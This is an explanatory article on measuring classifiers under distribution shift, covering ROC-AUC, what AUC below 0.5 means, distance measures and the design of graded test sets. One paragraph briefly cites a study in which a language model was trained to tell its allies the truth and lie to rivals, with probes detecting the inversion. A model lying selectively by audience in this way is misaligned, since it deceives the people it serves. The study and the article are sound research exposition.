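# Testing classifiers on near and far distribution shifts, and what a ROC-AUC below 0.5 means

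## What does ROC-AUC measure when a classifier meets unfamiliar data?

A classifier is a program that assigns inputs to categories, such as a brain scan to "abnormal" or "normal", or a statement to "true" or "false". Developers fit it to labelled examples and then test it on others. For two categories, a common measure of performance is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (ROC-AUC, AUROC or AUC). It is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen member of one class, the "positive" class, than to a randomly chosen member of the other. The AUC is 1 if every positive example scores higher than every negative one, and about 0.5 if the scores are random.

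Researchers often compute AUC on several test sets that differ increasingly from the training data, to find out whether the classifier has learned something that holds beyond its training examples. The score usually drops. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained classifiers to tell correct medical answers from incorrect ones, using questions in the style of the US licensing exam. The average AUC was 0.775 on unseen questions from the same collection and 0.21 lower on questions from Indian medical entrance exams. In some other experiments AUC falls below 0.5, which means that the classifier ranks negatives above positives more often than the reverse. Interpreting such a score correctly requires knowing what changed between the two sets of data.

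### Training data, test data and three kinds of shift

Statisticians describe a source of data as a probability distribution P(X, Y), which gives the probability of each combination of input X and label Y. The ordinary test of a classifier splits one dataset at random, fits the classifier to one part and scores it on the held-out part. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, point out that this is reasonable as long as training and test data are independent draws from the same distribution. A random split roughly guarantees this. A good held-out score therefore shows that the classifier has done more than memorise its examples, but it is weak evidence of how well the classifier will perform on data from another hospital, country or year.

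Any difference between the training distribution and the test distribution is a distribution shift. The joint distribution factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y)

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that models students' learning, uses these factors to sort shifts into three kinds.

- Covariate shift changes the inputs, P(X), and leaves the relation between input and label, P(Y | X), as it was. Mishra and colleagues produced something close to this when they had a language model rewrite textbook-style medical statements as clinical shorthand and as internet slang. The wording changed, and the correct statements stayed correct.
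- Label shift changes the class proportions, P(Y), and leaves the make-up of each class, P(X | Y), alone. A screening programme might see far fewer sick people than a hospital ward does, even if the sick people in both places look alike.
- Concept shift, or concept drift, changes P(Y | X), so that the same input now deserves a different label. A film recommender built on American viewers can run into this abroad, where the same film may get a different reception.

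Real shifts often mix several kinds of change. Mishra and colleagues complain that most comparisons between datasets change the writing style, the topics and the way the wrong answers were written at once, so nobody can tell which change lowered performance.

### Linear probes and their scores

Much of the recent evidence on near and far shifts comes from probes. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. A probe is a simple classifier, usually a linear one, that takes one of these lists as its input and predicts some property of the text. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fitted probes that separate harmful requests from harmless ones, using lists of 3,584 to 5,120 numbers. The score of such a probe is

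s = w · x + b

where x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. To compute it, one multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and adds b.

The vector w is a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the score measures how far along that direction an input lies. Tsatsos notes that movement perpendicular to w leaves the score unchanged. A new kind of text can therefore move the activations a long way without changing the scores, while a much smaller movement along w can change every score.

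Training also fixes which end of the score scale means "positive". In Tsatsos's probes, a higher score means "unsafe". Researchers have to keep this direction when they move to new data, because otherwise they could turn any AUC below 0.5 into one above it by flipping the sign after seeing the result.

### From six scores to a curve

A classifier turns scores into decisions with a threshold, labeling every example that scores at or above it as positive. The true positive rate is the share of actual positives that score at or above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that do. Both rates rise as the threshold falls. As *Attributing AUC-ROC to Analyze Binary Classifier Performance* (2022) explains, the ROC curve plots this trade-off, and AUC is the area under the curve.

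In an example from the same paper, three positives have scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, and three negatives have scores of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. Lowering the threshold step by step gives five points on the ROC curve.

| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

With the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis, the curve rises to 2/3, moves right to 1/3, rises to 1 and moves right to the edge. The area under it is (1/3 × 2/3) + (2/3 × 1) = 8/9, or about 0.89.

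Counting pairs gives the same area without using thresholds. Three positives and three negatives make nine positive–negative pairs. Each of the two positives at 0.5 scores higher than all three negatives, which makes six correct pairs. The positive at 0.2 scores higher than the two negatives at 0.1 but lower than the one at 0.3, which adds two more. The total is eight correct pairs out of nine, or 8/9.

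The two always agree. The curve moves right whenever a negative passes the threshold, and its height at that moment is the share of positives that outscore that negative. Averaging these heights over all the negatives gives the area, and it also gives the share of correctly ordered pairs. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) proves the continuous version with a short integral. Where scores can tie, a tied pair counts half:

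AUC = Pr(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ Pr(s⁺ = s⁻)

Here s⁺ is the score of a random positive and s⁻ the score of a random negative.

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this interpretation to radiologists. In their example, one reader rated CT images of 109 patients on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". The 58 normal and 51 abnormal cases make 2,958 pairs. Each pair scores 1 if the abnormal case was rated higher, ½ if the ratings tied, and 0 if the normal case was rated higher. The total is 2,642, or 0.893 per pair, which equals the area under the reader's ROC curve when straight lines join its points. This equality holds for score distributions of any shape, although a formula that calculates AUC from their means and standard deviations assumes they are normal.

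### Reversed scores, and the values 0.5 and 0

Multiplying all six scores by −1 reverses the order of every pair. The eight correct pairs become wrong, the one wrong pair becomes correct, and the AUC drops from 8/9 to 1/9. In general, reversing a score turns an AUC of *a* into 1 − *a*. This holds with ties too, because a tied pair still counts as half a point. Swapping the names of the two classes has the same effect, as Jayabahu (2026) observes in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, and doing both restores the original value. The choice of positive class therefore doesn't affect the AUC, provided the score direction is switched with it.

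A score unrelated to the label produces an AUC of 0.5, because a positive is then as likely to score below a negative as above it. But an AUC of 0.5 means only that positives rank no higher or lower than negatives on balance, and the score may still carry other information about the label. Suppose two positives score 0.1 and 0.9 and two negatives both score 0.5. Half the positive-negative pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.5, yet anyone who knew the pattern could tell the classes apart without error.

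An AUC of 0, unlike one of 0.5, requires every negative to outscore every positive, which is as strict an ordering as an AUC of 1. Jayabahu trained a language model to report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Probes fitted to conversations with allies to recover the true bit had an average AUC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. Reversing the sign of the scores would give an AUC of 0.994. An AUC reliably below 0.5 is an inversion if the score direction was fixed in advance.

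Older descriptions often leave out ROC-AUC values below 0.5. Hanley and McNeil describe the area under a fitted ROC curve as running from 0.5, "no apparent accuracy", to 1.0. That range is sensible for a radiologist who knows which end of the rating scale means disease, but a classifier's higher scores may not indicate the positive class on unfamiliar data.

### What changes AUC and what does not

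AUC depends only on the order of the scores. *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) states that any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves the curve and its area unchanged. Such transformations include adding the same constant to every score and applying the S-shaped function that converts a probe's score into a probability.

Accuracy at a fixed threshold can change when every score shifts by the same amount. With a threshold of 0.4, five of the six examples above are classified correctly. Adding 0.5 to every score puts all six above the threshold, so only the three positives are classified correctly. Accuracy drops from 83% to 50%, while the AUC stays at 8/9. A linear probe's scores shift in the same way if a new writing style moves all activations by the same vector v. Every score changes by w · v, so the order of the scores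 stays the same.

A medical model shows such an offset. *A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2026) describes a system that uses heart tracings to estimate the risk that the heart's main chamber pumps too weakly. On 4,092 external cases, it predicted an average risk of 28.4%, but only 8.72% of the patients had the condition. The researchers traced this to their training procedure, which had deliberately over-represented the rarer class. They corrected it with an increasing function fitted to their own validation data. The average prediction fell to 8.6%, while the AUC stayed at 0.878. They also converted their decision threshold to the new scale. The model would have flagged fewer patients if they had kept the old threshold.

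The best threshold can vary widely between test sets. For one of the language models that Mishra and colleagues probed, the threshold with the best balance of true and false positives ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across four writing styles. Low accuracy on shifted data may therefore come from a poorly chosen threshold, a worse ranking or both, whereas AUC measures only the ranking.

Label shift also does not change AUC, apart from sampling noise, because each pair contains one positive and one negative, however rare the positives are. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) shows how a threshold-based measure can mislead under label shift. On diabetes data with more positives in the test population than in the training population, one method seemed to gain 0.089 in F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, with no change in AUC. The F1 gain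 disappeared once the baseline method had its own threshold, chosen on the training population.

Covariate shift can move AUC in either direction, since the new inputs may be easier or harder to rank. Even a change in the mix of familiar inputs can move it. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) stresses that AUC also compares positives from one group with negatives from another. *Attributing AUC-ROC* divides the six examples into three groups of two, with AUCs of 1, 0 and 1. Their average is 2/3, well below the overall 8/9, because six of the nine positive-negative pairs combine examples from different groups. If the middle group's negative rises from 0.3 to 0.6 and its positive from 0.2 to 0.7, every group has an AUC of 1, but the overall AUC falls to 7/9 because that negative now outscores the two positives at 0.5 in the other groups.

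Concept shift harms a ranking most directly. If inputs that used to be positive are now mostly negative, the same scores tend to rank negatives above positives.

AUC has limits even when a classifier ranks examples well. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) argues that it doesn't measure whether probabilities are accurate or reflect that some errors do more harm than others. Because AUC is a count of pairs, a missed tumour and a false alarm weigh the same. These defects are serious when deciding whether to use a system in a clinic, but they matter less when testing whether a learned distinction carries over to new data, which is mostly a question about ranking.

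### Two tasks that share the words "near" and "far"

Researchers use AUC on unfamiliar data to measure two different things. One is generalisation, or how well the classifier does its original task on shifted data. For example, a probe trained to separate true from false statements about medicine is tested on true and false statements from another dataset, and "positive" still means "true".

The other task is out-of-distribution detection, which means identifying inputs that do not belong to the training distribution. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) says that most of this work concerns inputs from new classes, such as a photograph of an object that the classifier has no category for. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) describes the usual set-up, in which a detector gives each image a score and treats images above some threshold as familiar. In the AUC for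 this task, "positive" commonly means "from the training distribution" and "negative" means "from outside it". A value below 0.5 then means that the unfamiliar images tend to get higher familiarity scores than the familiar ones. This AUC does not measure whether the classifier confuses cats with dogs. In a variant called failure detection, the familiar class consists of the images that the classifier labels correctly.

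As test data gets farther from the training data, detection scores tend to rise and generalisation scores tend to fall. Yang and colleagues found that detectors generally did better on images farther from the training set, and *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a detection benchmark, labels its distant sets "Far/Easy-OOD".

The two jobs can also conflict. A sketch of a dog is unfamiliar in style but familiar in content, so a good dog classifier should still recognise it, while a detector that reacts to style will reject it. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proposes testing both jobs together, and reports that the leading detectors relied so heavily on changes of style that they could easily reject restyled images of known classes.

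## What makes one test distribution farther away than another?

Researchers define "near" and "far" in different ways. Some sort test sets by hand according to what has changed, while others calculate a distance. The two methods often give different results, so a finding that a probe fails "only on far shifts" is hard to interpret unless the researchers explain how they defined "far".

### The OpenOOD convention

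The best-known convention comes from out-of-distribution detection. In *OpenOOD*, a benchmark for image classifiers, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) call a test set near if it contains new classes in a style similar to the training images, and far if there is also an obvious change of domain. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as dogs and trucks, the near sets are two other collections of everyday photographs, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. The far sets include handwritten digits and close-ups of textures. The team removed 1,207 images from TinyImageNet because they showed CIFAR-10 classes.

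Recent papers still use this convention. *RankOOD* (2025) reports near and far results separately for its detection method. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş, 2026) uses OpenOOD's near and far sets to compare four ways of training a network. In *Near OOD Detection for Vision-Language Prompt Learning with Contrastive Logit Score* (Jung, Dipnall and colleagues, 2024), for example, unfamiliar kinds of flower are near for a model trained on flowers, while pictures of digits are far for a model trained on dogs.

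Whether a test set counts as near or far depends on the training set, and the sorting has changed over time. OpenOOD treats FashionMNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, as near to the handwritten digits of MNIST because the backgrounds look alike, but as far from CIFAR-10. In 2022 the far sets for ImageNet, a large photograph collection, were textures, handwritten digits and house numbers. The far sets that Genç and colleagues used in 2026 for a 200-class version of ImageNet also included iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals.

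Using new classes to make a test set more distant is of little use for testing whether a classifier generalises, because an image from a new class has no correct label among the old ones. A probe that classifies statements as true or false needs test sets that differ from its training data in some other way.

### Confusion log probability

Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, wanted a number in place of a hand-made category. Their confusion log probability (CLP) measures how easily a classifier mistakes the new images for members of the training classes, even after it has seen labelled examples of both. They pooled the two datasets, trained five networks to recognise all the classes in the pool, and gave them held-out images from the new dataset. The formula is

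CLP = log [ (1/n) Σₓ Σₖ cₖ(x) ]

where n is the number of new images x, k runs over the original training classes only, and cₖ(x) is the probability of class k for image x, averaged over the five networks. The inner sum is the total probability that the networks give to wrong, familiar classes. CLP is the logarithm of its average, so it is zero at most, and more negative values mean a greater distance.

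With CIFAR-10 as the training set, leopards have a CLP of −1.93 and oak trees −5.34. This means the networks gave the ten CIFAR-10 classes, which include cats and dogs but no plants, a combined probability that averaged about 15% for leopards and 0.5% for oak trees. Both are CIFAR-100 classes, and the CLPs in that dataset range from −0.8 to −7.4. Winkens and colleagues described CIFAR-100 as both near and far because a single label would hide this spread. Images of house numbers were farther away, at −7.6 to −12.1.

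CLP also depends on which dataset is used for training. When CIFAR-100 is the training set and CIFAR-10 supplies the new images, CLP ranges from −2.6 to −4.5. Unlike an ordinary distance, CLP can change when the datasets are swapped, because a broad training set may cover most of a narrow one without the reverse being true.

Winkens and colleagues call CIFAR-10 images a near shift for a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, and images of house numbers a far shift for one trained on CIFAR-10. These labels do not define an exact cut-off between near and far. CLP also requires labelled examples of the new classes, so it is better suited to designing a benchmark than to monitoring a system in use.

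### Three general distances

Other distances compare two collections of inputs without using class labels. To see how they differ, suppose each input is a single number. The training inputs are 0, 1 and 2, test set A contains 10, 11 and 12, and test set B contains 100, 101 and 102.

The proxy A-distance comes from a second classifier, whose only job is to tell training inputs from test inputs. One mixes the two collections, labels each input by its origin, trains the classifier on part of the mixture and measures its error rate ε on the rest. The distance is

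d = 2(1 − 2ε)

If the second classifier does no better than chance, ε is 0.5 and the distance is 0. If it makes no errors, the distance is 2, the maximum. It can separate both A and B from the training inputs without error, so both get a 2, although B is ten times as far away. Any difference that the second classifier can detect may also increase the distance. If all the test images came from a different brand of scanner, a faint pattern of noise could produce the maximum distance even if it had no effect on the original classifier's predictions.

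Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) starts from a kernel, which is a function k that gives a high value to similar inputs and a low one to dissimilar inputs. A common choice is exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), where σ sets how quickly similarity fades. One averages the similarity over pairs of training inputs, over pairs of test inputs, and over mixed pairs:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are training inputs, and y and y′ are test inputs. If the two distributions are the same, the three averages are equal and the result is 0. The result depends heavily on σ. With σ = 1, the mixed pairs have almost no similarity for either A or B, so MMD doesn't show which set is farther. With a very large σ, MMD mainly measures the difference between the averages of the two sets being compared. The kernel also needs a sensible way to compare inputs. Winkens and colleagues object to MMD on raw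 pixels because pixel-by-pixel distance can identify only nearly identical images.

Optimal transport defines the distance between the training and test distributions as the smallest average distance that the training inputs must move to match the test distribution. In the example, every training input moves by 10 to form A and by 100 to form B, so this measure does rank them. However, it treats all directions alike, so movement perpendicular to a linear probe's weight vector counts as much as an equally long movement along it, even though the perpendicular movement leaves the scores unchanged. Estimates are also poor in high dimensions unless the samples are very large, because smaller samples lie some way apart even when they come from the same distribution.

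All three depend on how the inputs are represented, so the same test sets can rank differently under two representations. Researchers often compare the outputs of a trained network instead of raw pixels or words. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) describes how BOSS, a collection of language tests, uses a model that turns sentences into vectors to estimate the distance between text datasets.

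### Diversity shift and correlation shift

A distance computed only from inputs cannot detect a change in how those inputs relate to the labels. Suppose a classifier scores pictures only by colour, with green counting as positive. In training, 90% of positives and 10% of negatives are green, and the rest are red. The AUC is 0.90 because 81% of positive–negative pairs are in the right order and the 18% that are ties count half. In the test set the percentages are reversed, so 81% of pairs are in the wrong order and the AUC is 0.10. If both classes are equally common, half the pictures are green in each set, so all three distances, applied to colour, are 0.

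Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, separate this kind of change from the appearance of new inputs. They consider features that do not determine the label, such as whether an aeroplane in a photograph is flying or on the ground. Let p be the training distribution and q the test distribution. Some values z of these features occur in only one of the two, and the researchers call this set S. The set T contains the values that occur in both. The two kinds of shift are

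D_div = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

D_cor = ½ ∫_T √(p(z) q(z)) Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)| dz

Diversity shift, D_div, is the average of the share of training data with features absent from the test data and the share of test data with features absent from the training data. Correlation shift, D_cor, measures how much the label probabilities change between the two sets for features that occur in both. It weights each feature by the square root of the product of its probabilities in the two sets, so features that are rare in either set get little weight. Both measures range from 0 to 1. In the colour example, diversity shift is 0 and correlation shift is 0.8.

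To estimate them, Ye and colleagues trained a network to tell training examples from test examples, much as for the proxy A-distance. Their network also received each example's label, so it could detect a change in how features and labels go together. They then estimated how common the network's learned features were in each set and calculated the two integrals from those estimates.

Most of the datasets in the study had mainly one kind of shift. Diversity shift dominated in PACS, which has images in several artistic styles, and in Camelyon17, which has tissue slides from several hospitals. Correlation shift dominated in Colored MNIST, where digits are red or green and the strong link between colour and label flips between training and test. More surprisingly, the estimates showed a non-trivial correlation shift between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, a later collection made to resemble it. People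 can hardly see a difference between the two, but networks do worse on the newer images, so datasets that look near can still differ in a way that affects a classifier.

This method needs labels from the test distribution, which researchers often lack. The formulas also assume that the classes are equally common in both sets, though Ye and colleagues note that reweighting the examples can achieve this.

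Whether a gap in the training data counts as a diversity shift depends on its size relative to how quickly the correct answer changes as the inputs change. Dimitriadis and colleagues illustrate this with a wavy surface, cos(X₁) × cos(X₂). If the training data lack a few patches much smaller than a wave, a model can fill them in from the surrounding points, and the researchers count the test as in-distribution. If the missing region is about as large as a wave, they count it as a diversity shift.

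*Broadening the training set for alignment*, a forum post from January 2026, illustrates a related point with a network trained on forks with three and five tines. A four-tined fork is new but falls between the training examples. A six-tined fork is outside the training range on one dimension, and a two-tined wooden fork seen from below under strange lighting is outside it on several.

### Materials that only seemed unfamiliar

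Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, examined how often intuitive categories produce a real gap. They used three databases of calculated material properties, with about 76,000, 146,000 and one million entries. The main task was to predict formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. For each test they removed a whole group of materials from training and used it as the test set. They defined the groups in six ways:

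- materials containing a given element
- materials containing any element from a given row of the periodic table
- materials containing any element from a given column of the table
- materials with a given space group, a detailed description of a crystal's symmetry
- materials with a given point group, a coarser description
- materials with a given crystal system, such as cubic, which is coarser still.

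The researchers excluded groups with fewer than 200 test materials, which left over 700 tasks. They ran several kinds of model, from simple decision-tree ensembles to neural networks, and scored them with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and has no lower limit.

Most tasks were easy. On the Materials Project database, a graph neural network called ALIGNN had an R² above 0.95 on 85% of the tasks that left out one element. XGBoost, a much simpler tree-based model, did so on 68%. The tasks that left out a space group were even easier, and ALIGNN's R² was above 0.95 on all of them and above 0.98 on 88%. The clearest failures involved hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen.

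To explain the difference, Li and colleagues looked at where the test materials lay in the models' representation space. They projected the representations onto a plane and estimated how densely the training materials covered the position of each test material. Those above a fixed density counted as inside the training region. They found that test sets from the easy tasks lay largely inside it and those from the hard tasks largely outside, and gave shares for these examples:

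| Materials left out of training | Database | Share of test materials inside the training region |
|---|---|---|
| Containing an element from the fifth row | Materials Project | 93% |
| With five or more elements | Materials Project | 92% |
| Containing magnesium | JARVIS | 76% |
| Containing oxygen | JARVIS | 13% |
| Containing hydrogen | OQMD | 13% |

The same pattern appeared within a single task. For oxygen, R² was above 0.9 on the few materials inside the region and close to 0 on the others.

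Earlier work trained large models on simpler compounds and presented their success on materials with five or more elements as an emergent ability. Li and colleagues consider it interpolation, because 92% of the test materials were inside the training region. The error on these materials was even lower than on an ordinary held-out set. More training data steadily reduced the error on this easy task, but on the hard task of hydrogen compounds in the OQMD database, going from 10,000 to one million training materials increased the error fivefold.

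Intuitive categories can overstate how far a test set is from the training data. Magnesium may be absent from the training data, but most of the models describe an element by properties such as electronegativity and its position in the periodic table, and other elements have similar values. Symmetry labels can mislead in the same way, because a slight distortion of a cubic crystal changes its category but hardly changes its structure. Distance also depends on how a model represents its input. A language model that read text descriptions of the crystals did worst on most of the tasks that left out an element. Li and colleagues suggest that it treated each element's name as a separate token, with no built-in indication of which elements are alike.

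The density method is only a rough guide. It relies on a two-dimensional projection and a chosen threshold, and some materials in dense regions still had large errors. A low R² does not always mean a poor ranking. ALIGNN's predictions for oxygen compounds were systematically too high, but their correlation with the true values was 0.9.

### Distance and difficulty

Scores can also fall on a test set because its examples are harder, whether or not they are unfamiliar. Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, trained three small models on ARC-TGI, a program that generates many versions of puzzles about coloured grids. The solver must work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid. The models' best scores were 54.4%, 32.8% and 21.1% on new versions of familiar puzzles, but 3.5%, 2.75% and 2.0% on the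 original ARC-AGI evaluation puzzles. The researchers caution that the ARC-AGI puzzles differ in both novelty and difficulty, so unfamiliar rules may not explain the whole drop.

They also ran a more controlled test that changed only the grid size and kept the rules the same. They trained each model on either small or large grids, then tested it on both.

| Model | Small grids, trained on small | Small grids, trained on large | Large grids, trained on large | Large grids, trained on small |
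|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder-only | 68.5% | 51.4% | 65.0% | 24.3% |
| Mixture-of-experts | 53.1% | 36.4% | 42.4% | 12.7% |
| Encoder-decoder | 64.4% | 45.0% | 33.9% | 5.9% |

When the encoder-decoder model trains on large grids, it scores 33.9% on large grids and 45.0% on small ones. Small grids are much easier for this model, which scores 64.4% on them when it trains on them, so the shift lowers its score by 19.4 points. Comparison with a model trained on the shifted data, or target-trained reference, helps to separate the effect of distance from that of difficulty. The drop is larger in the other direction, at 28.0 points. For the decoder-only model, the two drops are 17.1 and 40.7 points. As with CLP, the size of the shift depends on the starting point. These figures come from one model of each type, and Nishat and colleagues did not measure how much the results vary between training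 runs.

Difficulty depends on the classifier as well as on the data. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) measures an image's difficulty by how much an ensemble of trained networks disagrees about it, which requires no labels. The networks sometimes mostly agreed on a wrong answer, and those images tended to contain misleading features typical of one wrong class.

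Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, describe another signal that needs no labels. They calculated how much of the total squared activation in a language model's last layer came from the largest 10% of entries. A higher share means a sparser representation. The title presents sparsity as a sign of distance, but the current version of the paper mostly describes it as a sign of difficulty. Sparsity increased with harder mathematics problems, longer texts, and more wrong options added to otherwise unchanged multiple-choice questions.

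Jin and colleagues also trained models from scratch on an artificial set of facts, where they knew which combinations of rules were new. In the largest model, after 2,000 training steps, sparsity was 46.1% for memorised facts, 46.4% for familiar kinds of combination and 46.7% for unfamiliar ones. Accuracy on the same three groups was 83%, 63% and 34%, so sparsity changed very little while performance changed a lot. The smaller models showed no clear trend. The researchers describe the effect as noisy for single inputs and visible mainly in averages over a dataset. Higher sparsity may therefore mean that a test set is unfamiliar, hard or both.

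*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports a result that seems to conflict with this. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into a larger set of features that people can try to interpret. Unusual inputs, including prompts with small typing errors, activated more of these features, many of them spurious. Both findings can be true, because one concerns raw activations in the last layer and the other concerns features extracted from activations. But they show that greater sparsity is not a general sign that a distribution is farther away. Both signals are also calculated without labels, so they would miss a reversal like the one in the colour example, where the pictures look the same and only their labels have changed.

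## How is a series of test sets of graded distance built?

A graded series is easiest to interpret if researchers decide in advance what will change from one test set to the next. They can then use a distance measure as a check, without relying on it to explain the results. The procedure has six steps:

1. State the concept and a rule for labelling it. The rule has to cover cases that do not occur in the training data. "True statements are positive" leaves open, for example, how to label a statement that was true ten years ago.
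2. List what may vary without affecting the rule, such as topic, wording, length and format.
3. Change one of these factors at a time.
4. Match the test sets for class balance and difficulty as closely as possible.
5. Fix the score direction on the training data and keep it for every test set.
6. Check a sample of the labels in every test set by hand.

An unnoticed change in a second factor can distort a test result, as an experiment in *Dataset Interfaces* (Vendrow, Jain and colleagues, 2023) shows. The team used pictures from an image generator to test whether a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs would recognise plates lying in grass. Accuracy was only 2%, but almost all the generated plates were empty, whereas ImageNet plates usually have food on them. When the team adapted the generator to imitate ImageNet's plates, putting them in grass reduced accuracy only from 90% to 75%,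 while emptying the plates reduced it to 6%. The team also paid people to check that pictures contained both the right object and the intended change, which is a useful precaution with any generated test set.

Each test set in the series can add one change to the previous set, or each can make a single change to the same starting set. If the changes accumulate, each set differs from the training data in more ways than the one before, but a failure at one step may carry over to all the later ones. Separate changes make it clearer which one caused a failure, but someone has to judge which changes are larger.

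AUC depends on what each class contains but not on how many examples it has, so matching the classes takes more than equal numbers of positives and negatives. For example, if the true statements in a test set are longer than the false ones, length becomes a new clue to the label. Reusing the same facts in different wording is one way to keep difficulty similar.

Label errors have a predictable effect if they are random. Suppose a fraction *e* of the examples labelled positive are really negative, and the same fraction of those labelled negative are really positive. A classifier whose AUC would be *A* with correct labels then has a measured AUC of

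0.5 + (1 − 2*e*)(*A* − 0.5)

*Augment like there's no tomorrow* (Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues, 2022) estimates the share of wrong labels in six collections of tissue images at between 0.03% and 17%. At 17%, even a perfect ranking would have a measured AUC of only 0.83. Random errors pull the AUC towards 0.5 but cannot push it below 0.5 unless most labels are wrong. A mistake in applying the labelling rule can easily make most labels wrong. If someone adds "not" to every statement in a test set and forgets to swap the labels, every label is wrong (*e* = 1) and an AUC of 0.95 becomes 0.05.

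### A continuous dial

Some series vary a single quantity in small steps. In *How Robust Is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022) varied the correlation between an image's source and its label in two collections of real images. The task in Camelyon17, the hospital tissue slides mentioned earlier, is to detect breast cancer, and the task in FMoW is to name the type of infrastructure in satellite images from five continents. The researchers set the correlation by removing some of the training images. With two hospitals and a correlation of 1, for example, all the healthy training tissue would come from one hospital and all the cancerous tissue from the other. The test images came from other sources and stayed the same throughout. The team called the adjustable versions Camelyon17-CS and FMoW-CS, for "controllable shift".

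The researchers compared three ways of learning features from images. Supervised networks learn from the labels, self-supervised networks learn to match altered versions of the same image, and autoencoders learn to reconstruct images. The table shows average accuracy for Camelyon17 and accuracy on the worst-scoring group of images for FMoW. In every case, they retrained the network's last layer on a small sample of the shifted data.

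| Dataset and correlation in training | Supervised | Self-supervised | Autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, original data | 86.8% | 89.8% | 86.9% |
| Camelyon17-CS, 0.5 | 81.5% | 85.7% | 86.3% |
| Camelyon17-CS, 1 | 73.4% | 80.9% | 83.1% |
| FMoW, original data | 35.6% | 29.6% | 22.8% |
| FMoW-CS, 0.5 | 32.3% | 30.0% | 20.5% |
| FMoW-CS, 1 | 25.7% | 26.9% | 18.3% |

Supervised networks lost the most accuracy on both datasets as the correlation rose, and on FMoW they lost their lead. The Camelyon17 figures vary a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6 points for the supervised networks at a correlation of 1.

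Varying the correlation in the training set this way shows how performance changes with the strength of one known cause. The test images stay the same, so their difficulty does too. But each setting requires a new classifier, and removing training images has side effects. On FMoW-CS, the gap between the supervised networks' accuracy on the ordinary and shifted test sets shrank as the correlation rose, from 25.1 points at 0.5 to 12.3 at 1. Shi and colleagues attribute this mainly to lower accuracy on the ordinary test set.

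Researchers can also build a series by altering a single test set by increasing amounts. Pohjonen and colleagues applied 15 transformations, such as blurring, brightening and compression, to 5,655 prostate images at increasing strengths. Any change in AUC must then come from the transformation, because the images are otherwise the same. Four training methods had similar AUCs on the original images but differed widely on the altered ones. When the researchers doubled the brightness, one method's AUC was 0.461 higher than another's. However, such transformations are artificial, and the strength of a blur cannot be compared with the strength of a colour change.

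Whether an inversion can appear depends on how far the series shifts the correlation between colour and label. Take the classifier from the previous section that treats green pictures as positive. If a share *p* of the test positives and a share 1 − *p* of the test negatives are green, its AUC is exactly *p*. Lowering *p* from 0.9 to 0.5 removes the link between colour and label and lowers the AUC to chance. Only test sets with *p* below 0.5, where the link is reversed, give an AUC below 0.5. Many studies stop at zero correlation, so they can show that a classifier relies on a shortcut feature without producing an inversion.

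### Shifts by named factor

A wider approach is to describe each example by several attributes and change their distribution in specified ways. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, illustrate this with drawings of coloured shapes, where the task is to recognise the shape. They define three kinds of shift:

- Under spurious correlation, colour and shape go together in training. For example, most ellipses are blue and most hearts are red.
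- Under low-data drift, some colours are rare in training, so the classifier might see only a handful of red shapes.
- Under unseen data shift, a colour is missing from training altogether.

The test set contains all combinations of colour and shape equally often in each case, so it does not favour any particular shortcut. The team trained more than 85,000 models, using 19 methods on six datasets. Training a second network to redraw the training images with different attributes was the most consistent method under spurious correlation. Starting from a network already trained on ImageNet was the most consistent under low-data drift. A single "robustness" score would not have shown that the best method varied with both the type of shift and the dataset. The researchers found no easy way to predict which method would be best.

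This design requires attribute labels for every image, so it can only vary labelled attributes. The factors also have no natural order. For example, the definitions don't make an unseen colour a farther shift than a reversed correlation.

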